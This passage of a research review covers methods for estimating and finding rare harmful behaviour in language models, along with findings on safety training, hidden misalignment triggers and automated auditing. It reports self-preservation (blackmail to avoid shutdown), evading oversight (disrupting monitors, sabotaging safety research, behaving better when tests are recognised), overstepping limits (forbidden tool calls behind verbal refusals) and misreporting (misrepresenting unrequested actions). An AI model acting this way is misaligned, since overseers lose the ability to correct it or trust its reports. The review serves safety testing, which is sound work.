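Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to match estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They could estimate risks of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. The advantage over ordinary sampling was larger for sycophancy than for hallucination, which was more common on their test questions.

The benchmark for these comparisons was uncertain. A request that produced ten harmful answers in 10,000 samples could have a true risk anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.18%. Angell and colleagues also left out requests that produced no harmful answers in the 10,000 ordinary samples, so their lowest estimates, one of which was 5 in a trillion, are unconfirmed.

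In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) independently tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B with 1,024 samples and averaged the results of five runs.

| Type of harm | Risk from 10,000 ordinary samples | Estimate by importance sampling | Error | Share of importance samples that were harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.6% | 1.8% | 31% | 2.3% |
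| Hate and harassment | 3.8% | 2.1% | 44% | 1.9% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.57% | 129% | 0.39% |

The last column helps explain the errors. Importance sampling saves effort by drawing harmful answers more often than the model would, but in two of the three categories this version drew them less often. For disinformation, a single ordinary sample of 1,024 answers would have had a standard error of only about 19%. The method depends heavily on choosing a good distribution, so these results may understate what it can do with a better one.

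Liu and colleagues propose an alternative that samples only from the original model. At several points while the model is writing, their method copies partial answers from groups with few examples and drops some from crowded groups. It then adjusts the weights so each group keeps the same total probability. Its errors in the same three categories were 14%, 16% and 26%. The 26% error, for illegal goods, is hard to distinguish from noise because that benchmark is based on only about 25 harmful answers.

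Liu and colleagues' method is more accurate than importance sampling when evaluators broaden their definition of harm. In a test with a small story-writing model, they lowered the score at which a story counted as toxic and reused the existing samples. The error of the importance-sampling estimate grew from 3% to 58%, because its sampling distribution targeted the old definition and rarely produced the stories that counted as toxic only under the new one. The error of the best versions of their method stayed within about 4%.

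Estimates of much smaller risks are less reliable. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studied events with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, using models with at most four layers. Importance sampling over prompts often found no examples and estimated the probability as zero. Another method, which tended to overestimate, scored better when the scoring penalized underestimates heavily. A less biased method usually scored better when the scoring treated both kinds of error equally. A team checking for catastrophic failures might reasonably choose the method that overestimates.

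### Forecasting the riskiest prompt

Importance sampling estimates the risk of prompts that testers already have. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead forecast the highest query risk among many prompts that nobody has tested. They used extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate floods worse than any on record. The method takes four steps:

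1. Estimate the query risk Q of each prompt in a small test set.
2. Convert each risk to a score, s = −ln(−ln Q), which rises as the risk rises.
3. Fit a straight line, ln S(s) = a × s + b, to the ten highest scores, where S(s) is the share of prompts that score above s.
4. Extend the line to the score that one prompt in n should exceed, s(n) = −(ln n + b)/a, and convert it back to a risk, e^(−e^(−s(n))).

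Jones and colleagues print the formula in step 4 with a sign error, corrected here.

Suppose one test prompt in 100 has a risk above 10^−5, and one in 1,000 has a risk above 10^−3. As the number of prompts grows tenfold, the size of the exponent shrinks from 5 to 3, or by a factor of 0.6. If the trend follows a straight line, it shrinks by the same factor with each further tenfold increase. The forecast for one prompt in 10,000 is then 10^−1.8, or 1.6%, and for one in 100,000 it is 10^−1.08, or 8.3%. Even if no prompt in a test of 1,000 had a risk much above 0.1%, the forecast would thus include a much riskier prompt in a large deployment.

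The forecast assumes that the line stays straight far beyond the test data. It also assumes that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution, and that the test set includes the kinds of prompt with the highest risks.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using up to 1,000 prompts to forecast results for 10,000 or more. To reduce computation, they mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword. They compared the method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The table shows the average errors as factors, converted from the powers of ten they report.

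| Quantity forecast | Typical error, extreme value method | Typical error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest query risk | 50-fold | 230-fold |
| Share of prompts above a chosen risk | 6-fold | 4,500-fold |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer | 20-fold | 330-fold |

Forecasts of the highest risk were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. The typical error was so large that the remaining forecasts must have been off by a factor of more than 100 on average. The method underestimated the highest risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell-curve method.

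The forecasting method did better when Jones and colleagues sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for useful instructions. Its forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5, compared with a factor of 3 when assuming that the worst test prompt was the worst overall. However, these risks were higher, which leaves less room for large errors, and the forecasts extended to only 10,000 prompts.

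The forecasts were somewhat useful for red-teaming. Jones and colleagues used them to decide which of two models should generate attack prompts on a fixed budget. Their choice was correct 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the model that was more often the right choice. When the two options differed more than a hundredfold in the risk they would uncover, their choice was correct 79% of the time.

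### Forecasts from reworded requests

Angell and colleagues applied the same idea to 7,725 rewordings of StrongREJECT requests. They used 30% of the rewordings to forecast the highest query risk among the rest. If F(τ) is the share of test prompts with a risk no higher than τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)^n

For example, if 1% of test prompts have a risk above 10%, there is a 63% chance that 100 new prompts will include at least one above 10%. The forecasts closely matched the results, but this test was easier than the one Jones and colleagues set. The formula doesn't extrapolate beyond the observed distribution, so it assigns zero probability to a risk higher than any in the test set.

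Angell and colleagues also split the rewordings at random. Each request had 25, so nearly every request had some among both the test prompts and the prompts to be forecast. Holding out all the rewordings of some requests would show whether the forecast works for new requests.

### Why rare kinds of prompt break the forecast

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested Jones and colleagues' forecasting method on real user prompts labeled "toxic" in WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. They measured the probability that a model's reply began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

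Such errors can occur when the test set is missing a rare kind of prompt. Suppose 0.3% of prompts belong to a kind with a very high risk. A test of 100 prompts has a 74% chance of including none of them, while 10,000 prompts in real use will include about 30. When that happens, the line describes only the common prompts, and fitting it more carefully will not reveal the rare ones. Forecasts are therefore least reliable when the worst risks are concentrated in a few rare contexts.

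The forecast can also be too high or too low if the trend curves. If the highest risks grow faster than a straight line, the forecast will be too low even when the test set includes every kind of prompt.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its highest risks fall closer to the line. One version of this training barely changed the model and cut the forecast's squared error on the toxic prompts by a factor of about three. The training needs many examples of the prompts the model will receive, so it may not help with kinds of prompts that nobody has collected.

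### Small changes in wording

Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, rephrase 309 of the original requests in 25 ways each. The rephrasings mostly kept the original meaning, much as different users might word the same request, and were not attempts to defeat safety training. Even so, rephrasing a request could change its query risk by several orders of magnitude.

For a request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated risk with Llama-3.1-8B was about one in 8 million for the original wording and 28% for the worst of the 25 rewordings. The estimate rose from about one in a million to 19% with Phi-4, and from 0.02% to 45% with Qwen2.5-7B. The exact ratios are doubtful because the lowest estimates are hard to check.

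The highest of 25 noisy estimates is also likely to be too high. Angell and colleagues guarded against this by drawing 100 ordinary samples for both the original wording and the worst rewording of each of 100 requests.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, original wording | Requests with a harmful answer, worst rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

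The increase held up in the new samples, so lucky estimates can't explain it. But the comparison is between one original wording and the worst of 25, and a typical rewording probably makes much less difference.

The worst rewording of a request sometimes differed between models. For the request about xenophobia, it was the same for Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-7B but different for Llama-3.1-8B. For a request about belittling someone because of their gender, it was different for all three. Two examples are too few to establish how often a dangerous wording carries over to other models, but they suggest that testers should not assume it will.

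This sensitivity to wording is a problem for any map of risky inputs, including the grid of failure regions that Munshi and colleagues drew, because each point represents one wording and its neighbors may have very different risks. Every model in the radiology study was given the same wording, so we also don't know whether the 15 worst questions would still be the worst if rephrased.

A more stable measure is the average query risk over the ways people actually phrase a request. Suppose a request has 26 equally common wordings, one with a risk of 28% and the others with almost none. Its average risk is about 1.1%. A tester who picks one wording at random and samples it 100 times has about a 4% chance of finding the problem. Picking a new wording at random for each of the 100 samples raises that chance to about 66%.

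## Safety training that works in some settings and not others

Safety training, which rewards or demonstrates good behavior, mainly changes what a model does in situations like those it covered. It can therefore remove misbehavior from some settings and leave it almost unchanged in others, so that the remaining misbehavior is clustered. The model will seem safe to a tester who looks only at the settings where the training worked.

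### Safe in chats, unsafe with tools

In a November 2025 study by MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic, models learned to cheat on coding tasks during a realistic training process. Rogero recounts that this drastically increased other misbehavior, including deception, disrupting monitors and sabotaging safety research. The researchers then gave the models safety training on chat-like prompts. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the misbehavior disappeared from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on tests where the model worked as an agent, though the average across those tests was probably lower.

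Safety training that works better in some settings than in others can make misbehavior look more concentrated even though no setting has become worse. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of chats and 10% of agent tasks, and agent tasks are a fifth of its use, so they account for a fifth of its misbehavior. If training removes all the misbehavior from chats and 30% of it from agent tasks, agent tasks will account for all the remaining misbehavior, even though their rate has fallen to 7% and the overall rate has fallen from 10% to 1.4%.

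Anthropic's released models had a similar gap. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all of the Claude 4 models' training against harmful behavior consisted of chats without tools. In fictional tests where they worked as agents, those models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues considered whether some other part of the training had encouraged the blackmail, but concluded that the main cause was too little safety training in agentic settings.

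One of their experiments supports this explanation. They added tool descriptions and longer, more varied background instructions to existing training chats, leaving the users' requests unchanged. Although the model never needed the tools, its behavior on the agent tests improved somewhat faster than with the plain chats. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4 was much more likely to sabotage research when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Companies that offer Claude under their own brand names may therefore get less benefit from its safety training than Anthropic's tests suggest.

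### Refusing in words and acting anyway

A model can even behave well and badly in the same run. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models simulated tools for looking up records in fields such as medicine, law and education, then asked for data the models should not have accessed. Most requests used a jailbreak. They used fixed rules to identify forbidden tool calls, so the counts of those calls don't depend on a judge's opinion.

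When the instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in words in 266 runs but made a forbidden tool call in 211 of them (79%). The rate was 7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and between 34% and 53% for the other four models. When the instructions urged caution instead, the rate ranged from 1% to 31%, but the six models still both refused in words and made a forbidden call in a total of 219 runs.

The study also found refusals or disclaimers in 432 of 900 unsafe runs for GPT-5.2, but this larger number is much less reliable because it comes from an exploratory keyword search that counted hedging as well as refusals. Across all six models, only 133 runs in that category met the study's definition of a refusal combined with a forbidden call, so at most 133 of the 432 GPT-5.2 runs could have met it.

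The study scored the model's final reply, which came after its tool calls, and counted it as a refusal only if it contained none of the private data. Some models may have looked up the records and then decided not to share them. This is less alarming than pretending to refuse, but in a real system the query would already have run.

Cartagena and Teixeira also argue that Claude's good record mostly reflects how rarely it used tools. With neutral instructions, it avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs, compared with 21% to 33% for the other five models, but it called no tools in 74% of runs. Among runs with at least one call, all six models were safe in only 11% to 24%. This comparison is unfair to Claude because making no call was usually the right response to these requests. In four of the six fields, any call to a data tool also counted as forbidden, so runs with a call were almost certain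 to be rated unsafe. A better test would check whether Claude used the tools normally when the request was legitimate.

Monitors should check what agents do as well as what they write. A monitor that read only the final replies would have recorded the 219 runs as successful refusals. Software that blocked forbidden calls and removed private data from tool results did not make the models attempt fewer forbidden calls. With neutral instructions, however, it reduced the share of runs that leaked private data by 6 to 31 percentage points. Blocking doesn't depend on how well safety training carries over to new settings, but someone has to specify the forbidden calls in advance.

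### Misbehavior that appears only with a cue

A formatting request is sometimes enough to bring out misbehavior. Dubiński and colleagues studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes it behave badly in general. For instance, models trained to write insecure code may also praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice.

They tested several remedies by asking eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, 100 times each. They then asked the same questions again with a cue that resembled the harmful training data.

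| Harmful training data and remedy | Cue | Misaligned answers without cue | Misaligned answers with cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, diluted to 20% with ordinary chats (GPT-4o) | Answer as a Python string | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| The same mixture (GPT-4.1) | Answer as a Python string | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Poisonous fish recipes, diluted to 20% with safe recipes (GPT-4o) | Mention of fishing or the sea | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions |
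| Insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary chats (GPT-4o) | Answer as a Python string | near 0% | 0.41% |
| Insecure code, requested for teaching (GPT-4.1) | Mention of a class | near 0% | 7.1% |

The remedies differed in effectiveness more than the paper's overall message suggests. Training on 10,000 ordinary chats afterwards left only about ten misaligned answers in 2,400 (0.41%), while diluting the insecure code with other data worked much less well. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers without the cue, so ordinary tests would have missed the problem at every level of dilution.

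This kind of misbehavior is extremely concentrated, but that helps testers only if they know the cue. Suppose 1% of prompts ask for a Python string, and the model gives misaligned answers to 22% of those and to no others. A tester who asks only for Python strings will get a misaligned answer to about one prompt in five. A tester who samples 1,000 prompts at random will get about two misaligned answers, and has an 11% chance of getting none. Dubiński and colleagues think testers are unlikely to guess such cues without knowing what was in the harmful training data. Developers have an advantage because they can search their own data for likely cues.

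Another remedy, inoculation prompting, adds to the training examples an instruction that makes the bad behavior seem acceptable or expected, so that the model is less likely to adopt it in general. Dubiński and colleagues tried this with examples that lead a model to identify as Hitler when a question asks for a particular answer format. Without inoculation, models asked for their name in that format answered "Hitler" 31% of the time. After training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", nine of ten models rarely or never gave that answer. But when the researchers put the instruction back in the prompt, the rate rose to nearly 100%. Even the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, often brought the persona back.

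These experiments were small and used deliberately harmful data, and less misbehavior remained with methods closer to those AI companies use. After training on wrong answers to trivia questions, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers under the inoculation instruction 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if it had written them itself. For DeepSeek-V3.1, including written reasoning in the training examples lowered the rate from 6.3% to 3.1%. MacDiarmid and others found that inoculation reduced misalignment by 75% to 90%, but they ran their tests without the training instruction, the cue most likely to bring the misalignment back.

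### Training on cases or on reasons

Good behavior can also spread well beyond the training examples. Kutasov and colleagues compared several ways of training Claude Sonnet 4 by measuring how often it misbehaved in three fictional tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Training | Average rate of misbehavior |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| Cases like the tests, with good behavior | 15% |
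| Cases like the tests, with good behavior and ethical reasoning | about 3% |
| Nearly three times as much of the same | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | about 1% |
| The same advice, without a final rewrite | 19% |

The advice data worked as well as the largest set of test-like cases, though it contained only one twenty-eighth as much text. It was also much less like the tests, because the user faced the dilemma and Claude only gave advice. But the advice barely helped without a final rewrite, in which Claude revised each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why.

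The more important difference appeared in separate automated audits covering a wider range of misbehavior. Training on test-like cases did not reduce misbehavior there, while the model trained on advice had the best overall result. Anthropic had used test-like cases in training Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model. That model almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer training. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments. Still, it shows how training on a test can stop it from detecting a problem the model still has.

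Training on documents about the constitution, combined with stories about admirable AIs, also helped, cutting the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later training.

A similar experiment at OpenAI had a much less encouraging result. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes training one model on 230,000 documents about AIs that chose to behave well, and another on the same number about AIs that chose to behave badly. Both models then learned mathematics, coding and reasoning, without any safety training. The first model gave better answers to multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents. In more realistic chats the two models showed little consistent difference, and on agent tasks neither differed from a model that had read no such documents. The quality and content of the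 documents may explain why Anthropic had more success, but the models and later training also differed.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides stronger evidence that narrow fixes can carry over to other settings. AI agents designed training to correct ten kinds of failure, such as deception and flattery, one at a time. The best fixes also worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained against, in audits lasting several turns, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. One likely reason is that the agents had to improve several benchmarks at once for each failure, including three for privacy violations (Anthropic, *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures*, 2026). But researchers already knew how to measure these failures, and the results don't show that a fix for one failure prevents another that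 nobody has thought to test.

Lindsey (2026) is more pessimistic, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey works at Anthropic and wrote this in December, seven months after Kutasov and colleagues published their results, so the company evidently doesn't regard the problem as solved. The two accounts are compatible. Some training carries over widely, but developers can't assume that theirs has until they test settings it didn't cover.

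### What retraining does to a map of trouble spots

Suppose a company lists the contexts where its model misbehaves most. They make up 10% of use and have a 6% rate of misbehavior, compared with 0.5% everywhere else, so the list covers 57% of all misbehavior. The company then retrains the model on those contexts, and their rate falls to 1% while the rate elsewhere stays at 0.5%. The overall rate has nearly halved, but the list now covers only 18% of the remaining misbehavior. Reviewers who still check only the listed contexts will miss most of it.

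A remedy can, though, make behavior worse in a particular context or improve it in contexts the remedy didn't target, and an overall average can hide either effect. Inoculated models identified as Hitler more often when given the training instruction than ordinary models did without it. Diluting insecure code with ordinary chats reduced misaligned answers on average but made them more common for a few questions. When Anthropic retrained Claude on relationship advice, flattery also fell in other topics, possibly because of the retraining.

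Nobody seems to have directly measured how long a list of the contexts where a model misbehaves stays valid after the model is updated. This probably depends on how detailed the list is. Specific cues seem short-lived. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the same inoculation training with different random seeds, and under the instruction "When roleplaying, be funny!" some of the resulting models never identified as Hitler while others did so up to 90% of the time. If a cue can trigger misbehavior after one training run but not after another identical one, a list of cues from the old model is little help in predicting which cues will affect the new one.

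Rankings of broader settings, such as fields of work, may stay useful for longer, even for a new model. In the tool-use study, human resources and law were the two safest fields for all six models under neutral instructions, and the worst field was always either education or computer infrastructure. However, the six models were available at the same time and faced the same scenarios, so the ranking may partly reflect how Cartagena and Teixeira designed the tasks in each field.

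A map is most likely to become outdated when developers have used it to choose training data, because the training then changes its worst contexts most. After such an update, the company could run the old and new models on the listed contexts and on a random selection of others, using the same judge. In the example above, the misbehavior rate in the listed contexts would fall from 12 times the rate elsewhere to twice. Reviewing those contexts would still find more misbehavior than random review, but not enough more to justify spending most of the reviewers' time on them.

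## Choosing where to aim red-team tests

A red-teamer often needs to find only one failure, because a single transcript of a model helping to plan a crime proves that this can happen and gives developers something to fix. A natural way to judge a red-team plan is therefore by its probability of finding at least one failure in a fixed number of tests. Software testers have studied since the 1980s whether they can raise that probability by dividing a program's inputs into regions and choosing how many tests to run in each.

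### The chance of finding at least one failure

Suppose a share θ of all inputs cause a failure. As with repeated tries at one prompt, n random tests find at least one failure with probability

P(random) = 1 − (1 − θ)^n

If the tester instead divides the inputs into k regions and runs nᵢ random tests in region i, which has failure rate θᵢ, the probability is

P(divided) = 1 − (1 − θ₁)^n₁ × (1 − θ₂)^n₂ × … × (1 − θₖ)^nₖ

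Suppose 1% of all inputs cause failures, and all of these fall in one half of the inputs, so that half has a failure rate of 2%. The tester can run 100 tests.

| How the tester spends 100 tests | Tests in the half with failures | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| At random | about 50 | 63.4% |
| Split evenly | 50 | 63.6% |
| 90/10, favoring the right half | 90 | 83.8% |
| 90/10, favoring the wrong half | 10 | 18.3% |

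Dividing the inputs adds almost nothing unless the tester also guesses where the failures are. A right guess gains 20 percentage points over the even split, and a wrong one loses 45. If the guess is right with probability q, the 90/10 split pays only when

0.838q + 0.183(1 − q) > 0.636

which means that q must be above 69%. A tester who picked the favored half by tossing a coin would find a failure only 51% of the time.

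A tester needs less confidence to justify a more cautious split. Putting 60 tests in the suspected half beats an even split if the guess is right more than 55% of the time. The best number to put there is 71 for a tester who is 70% sure, 84 for one who is 80% sure, and all 100 for one who is more than 88% sure. The gains are modest, though. At 70% confidence, the best split finds a failure 66.6% of the time, three points more than an even split.

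Weak hints are more useful when failures are rarer. If only one input in 10,000 fails, the 90/10 split beats an even split as long as the guess is right more than 50.2% of the time. When failures are common, extra tests in the right half are often wasted because earlier ones have already found something, but this hardly ever happens when failures are rare. Even with the right guess, though, 100 tests have only a 1.8% chance of finding a failure.

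### Early results from software testing

In 1984 Duran and Ntafos simulated programs divided into 25 or 50 regions, with one test in each. Each region had a 2% chance of failing on nearly all its inputs, and otherwise failed on less than 5% of them. Testing every region was barely better than testing at random. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, note that 32 random tests would have matched 25 tests spread across the regions, and might well take less effort than working out the regions.

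Hamlet and Taylor expected to find conditions that clearly favored dividing the inputs into regions and testing each one over testing at random. When they varied how many regions were bad and how uniformly those regions failed, random testing was always at least 80% as effective. When they made the bad regions hard for random inputs to reach, that figure fell to 77%. They concluded that dividing inputs helps only by putting more tests where failures are likely, and that having regions whose inputs all behave alike is not enough.

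Dividing the inputs into regions has limited benefit if the tester doesn't know where failures are likely. Suppose one input in 1,000 fails, and the tester happens to divide the inputs into 1,000 equal regions, one of which contains all the failures and nothing else. Testing one input from each region is certain to find a failure, but 1,000 random tests already have a 63% chance of finding one.

Testing obscure regions can also backfire. In one simulation with 24 regions that random inputs rarely reached, dividing the tests among regions was clearly better if each of those 24 had at least a 1% chance of failing on every input. If the chance was 0.1%, random testing was significantly better, because most of the divided tests went to obscure regions with no faults.

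Weyuker and Jeng (1991), in *Analyzing partition testing strategies*, explain these results mathematically. Dividing the inputs works well if it gathers the failures into a region where they are dense, but it can do much worse than random testing if the failures lie in a region that gets too few tests. Nair, James and colleagues (1998), in *A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies*, dispute some of the earlier pessimism and argue that dividing inputs is useful. For any split of the tests, they calculate the failure rate at which random testing would do equally well. In the example above, putting 90% of the tests in the right half is as good as random testing on a system that fails 1.8% of the time. If the 90% go to the wrong half, the equivalent rate is 0.2%.

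### A safe split when nobody knows where the failures are

Weyuker and Jeng proved that dividing the inputs into equal-sized regions and running the same number of tests in each never does worse than random testing. *On the relationship between partition and random testing* (Chen and Yu, 1994) generalized their results, which led to a rule called proportional allocation for regions of any size. For example, a region with 30% of the inputs gets 30% of the tests.

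The proof is short. Under proportional allocation, the chance that an average test passes, taken as a weighted geometric mean over the regions, is

(1 − θ₁)^(n₁/n) × … × (1 − θₖ)^(nₖ/n)

The weighted arithmetic mean of the same pass rates is 1 − θ, because the weights match the sizes of the regions. A geometric mean is never larger than an arithmetic mean, so the chance that all n tests pass is at most (1 − θ)^n, which is the chance under random testing.

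Proportional allocation is also the only split with this guarantee, as Chen, Tse and Yu (2001) explain in *Proportional sampling strategy*. Any other split gives some region less than its share, and the failures might all be there. When the numbers don't divide evenly, they recommend giving every region one test and then repeatedly adding a test to the region with the fewest tests for its size. With ten tests and regions that hold 60%, 30% and 10% of the inputs, this method gives the regions six, three and one test respectively.

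The guarantee is worth having, but the gain is usually small. In programs with planted errors, a version of proportional allocation that ran one test in each of many equal regions beat random testing by about 7.5% on average and 27% at best. Chen, Tse and Yu call proportional allocation the safe method for a tester with no information about where the failures are, but they don't claim it is the best method.

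For a chatbot, testers must also decide how to measure the size of a region. Chen, Tse and Yu count every possible input equally, partly because patterns of use are often unknown and change over time. Nobody can count a chatbot's possible inputs, so a region's share of real use is a more practical measure. But a topic with 0.1% of use would then get one test in 1,000, which is far too few if failures there could kill people. Despite their criticism, Hamlet and Taylor regard dividing inputs as the only way to look for catastrophic failures, because these may be too rare to appear in a random sample before they happen in use.

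### Spreading tests out

The inputs that make ordinary programs fail often form connected regions. If a programmer writes x + y > 3 instead of x + y > 4, the program fails when the sum is above 3 but no more than 4, and those inputs form a diagonal strip on a plot of x against y. *A Taxonomic Review of Adaptive Random Testing* (2019) describes two other patterns, compact blocks and scattered points. With strips or blocks, an input close to one that passed will probably pass too, so the next test should be further away.

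Adaptive random testing applies this idea. In the version that Chen, Leung and Mak (2004) introduced in *Adaptive Random Testing*, the computer draws ten random candidate inputs, measures how far each is from the nearest input already tested, and runs the most distant one. On 12 small numerical programs with planted errors, this method needed 1% to 52% fewer tests than random testing to find the first failure, and at least 34% fewer on nine of the programs.

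The drawback is that the number of distances to calculate grows with the square of the number of tests. A run of 1,000 tests takes about 5 million calculations, and one of 10,000 takes about 500 million. In *Adaptive random testing*, Arcuri and Briand (2011) argue that this makes the method impractical in most situations. They ran nearly ten trillion tests on 3,727 programs with artificial errors. On a simple program that classifies triangles, random testing found failures in a few milliseconds, while adaptive random testing took prohibitively long. Even with a small, fixed number of tests, adaptive random testing was only slightly more likely to find a failure. They add that earlier studies used programs that failed unreasonably often.

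Meyer (2011), in *Testing insights*, rejects any conclusion about testing drawn from artificial errors. This objection applies to both sides, since Chen, Leung and Mak also planted the errors in their 12 programs.

When testing a program that classifies triangles, calculating distances takes up most of the time because the program runs almost instantly. But a test of an AI agent may take minutes and need a second model to judge the result, so a few million distance calculations take little time by comparison. Yoon and Feldt (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications*, tried the method on prompt templates, which are fixed instructions with gaps for each user's input. They measured distance by comparing the text of the inputs, and found failures with fewer tests than usual. *Toward Cost-effective Adaptive Random Testing* (2023) reduces the calculations by searching only approximately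 for the nearest earlier test.

AI failures may not form connected regions. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request could change its query risk by several orders of magnitude, so a model's refusal of one wording is weak evidence that it will refuse another. Red-teamers would probably do better to spread their tests across situations and topics and try several wordings in each.

### Searching by category

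Some recent work searches over categories of request or situation instead of individual prompts. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) divided the ways an agent can go wrong into 16 categories. For each category, experts wrote seven scenarios and a language model used these to write 100 more, of which 60 remained after filtering. This gave 67 scenarios per category and 1,072 in total. In each run, another model played a user who pressured the agent for up to four turns. In one scenario, the agent finalized a building permit even though the records showed that a fire-safety reinspection was still pending.

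Jia and colleagues ran every scenario twice on each of 12 agents, once telling the agent it was trusted to work independently and once warning it not to exceed its authority. Agents behaved unsafely in 47.1% of runs on average, and the warning lowered the rate in most areas. Several categories had rates above 60%, including drifting from the original goal and trusting misleading information.

Running the same number of tests in each category is a reasonable way to explore when nobody knows which categories are worst. As with coding agents that overstate their success, targeting the worst categories afterwards would gain little, because a category where 60% of runs are unsafe yields only about 1.3 times as many unsafe runs as the average category.

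Guided search made a much bigger difference on the grid of prompts that Munshi and colleagues mapped. On Llama 3 8B, their search found 370 failing cells. With the same number of prompts, two established methods found 291 and 255, and random search found only 30. But the random prompts reached only 33 cells, so they must have been very similar to one another. A fairer baseline would have spread random prompts across the whole grid.

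### Letting early results guide later tests

Testers can also adjust the plan as results come in. Statisticians call choosing what to test next a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown odds. One standard solution is Thompson sampling, in which a computer keeps a range of plausible failure rates for each category. Before each test, it draws one rate at random from each range and tests the category with the highest draw.

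Suppose category A has had three failures in 20 tests, B none in 20, and C none in two. If every failure rate was equally plausible at the start, the average estimate of a category's failure rate is (failures + 1)/(tests + 2), which gives 18% for A, 5% for B and 25% for C. Category C will therefore get many of the next tests even though it has had no failures, because two tests are too few to rule out a high failure rate. After 18 more tests without a failure, its estimate would drop to 5%, and most tests would then go to A.

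This method can keep finding the same failure in A. Counting only new kinds of failure as successes would reduce this problem.

Active learning is a related approach in which a quick classifier selects cases, a slower judge examines them, and the verdicts help the classifier choose the next batch. OpenAI's LASER, a tool of this general kind, combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to find the conversations most worth evaluating.

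Hajra and colleagues search over a model's answers instead of its prompts. For a given harmful request, their method generates many partial answers, discards those that are redundant or unpromising, and completes only the rest. It matched the success rate of large-scale random sampling with 8% to 29% of the computation. The variety of the harmful answers it found also made them more useful for safety training. Attacks succeeded 24% of the time after training on these answers, compared with 36% after training on answers from ordinary sampling.

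### Automated auditors

Petri is an open-source tool that tests a model in whole scenarios. A researcher writes a seed instruction, which describes a situation in a few sentences. An auditor model then plays the user, simulates any tools, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. A judge scores each transcript for qualities such as deception and flattery, so people can read the worst ones first.

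Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) increased the number of scenarios from 111 to 181. Two auditors each ran every scenario once, for a total of 362 transcripts per model, and three judges scored every transcript. The newest models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, rarely deceived users or cooperated with misuse, while Grok 4 stood out for taking unrequested actions and then misrepresenting them.

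Models often recognize such scenarios as tests and may behave better as a result. Anthropic rewrote the seeds and added a filter that makes the auditor redo implausible messages. Together, these changes reduced signs of recognition by a median of 47% for Claude models. But some models also took fewer unrequested actions, apparently because the planted opportunities had become harder to notice. Finding less misbehavior after such a change doesn't necessarily mean the model is safer.

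In May 2026, Anthropic handed Petri over to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people would see Petri's results as neutral. Petri's third version can test a model inside the software that real users have.

Once auditors have found a failure, they can also test which conditions produce it. When Anthropic launched Petri in 2025, it placed models in fictional companies with evidence of wrongdoing in their files, and some models reported the company without being asked. Anthropic then changed one feature of the scenario at a time. Removing the model's instructions to act independently had the largest effect; for GPT-5, it lowered the average score for this behavior from about 0.25 to under 0.05. The seriousness of the offense mattered less, and models sometimes reported companies for harmless acts such as putting sugar in candy. Red teams looking for more such cases should therefore start with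 agents that have broad freedom to act.

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion tool that studies a single behavior in depth. One model works out what the behavior involves, writes scenarios to bring it out, and plays the user. A judge then scores each conversation from 1 to 10, and the main result is the share that score at least 7. On 40 transcripts, the best judge's scores correlated at 0.86 with human scores.

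To see how stable the results were, Gupta and colleagues ran 50 scenarios five times each. Some scenarios consistently produced the behavior, some consistently didn't, and the rest varied a good deal from run to run. The results for the worst scenarios were therefore not just due to chance, at least for the same model.

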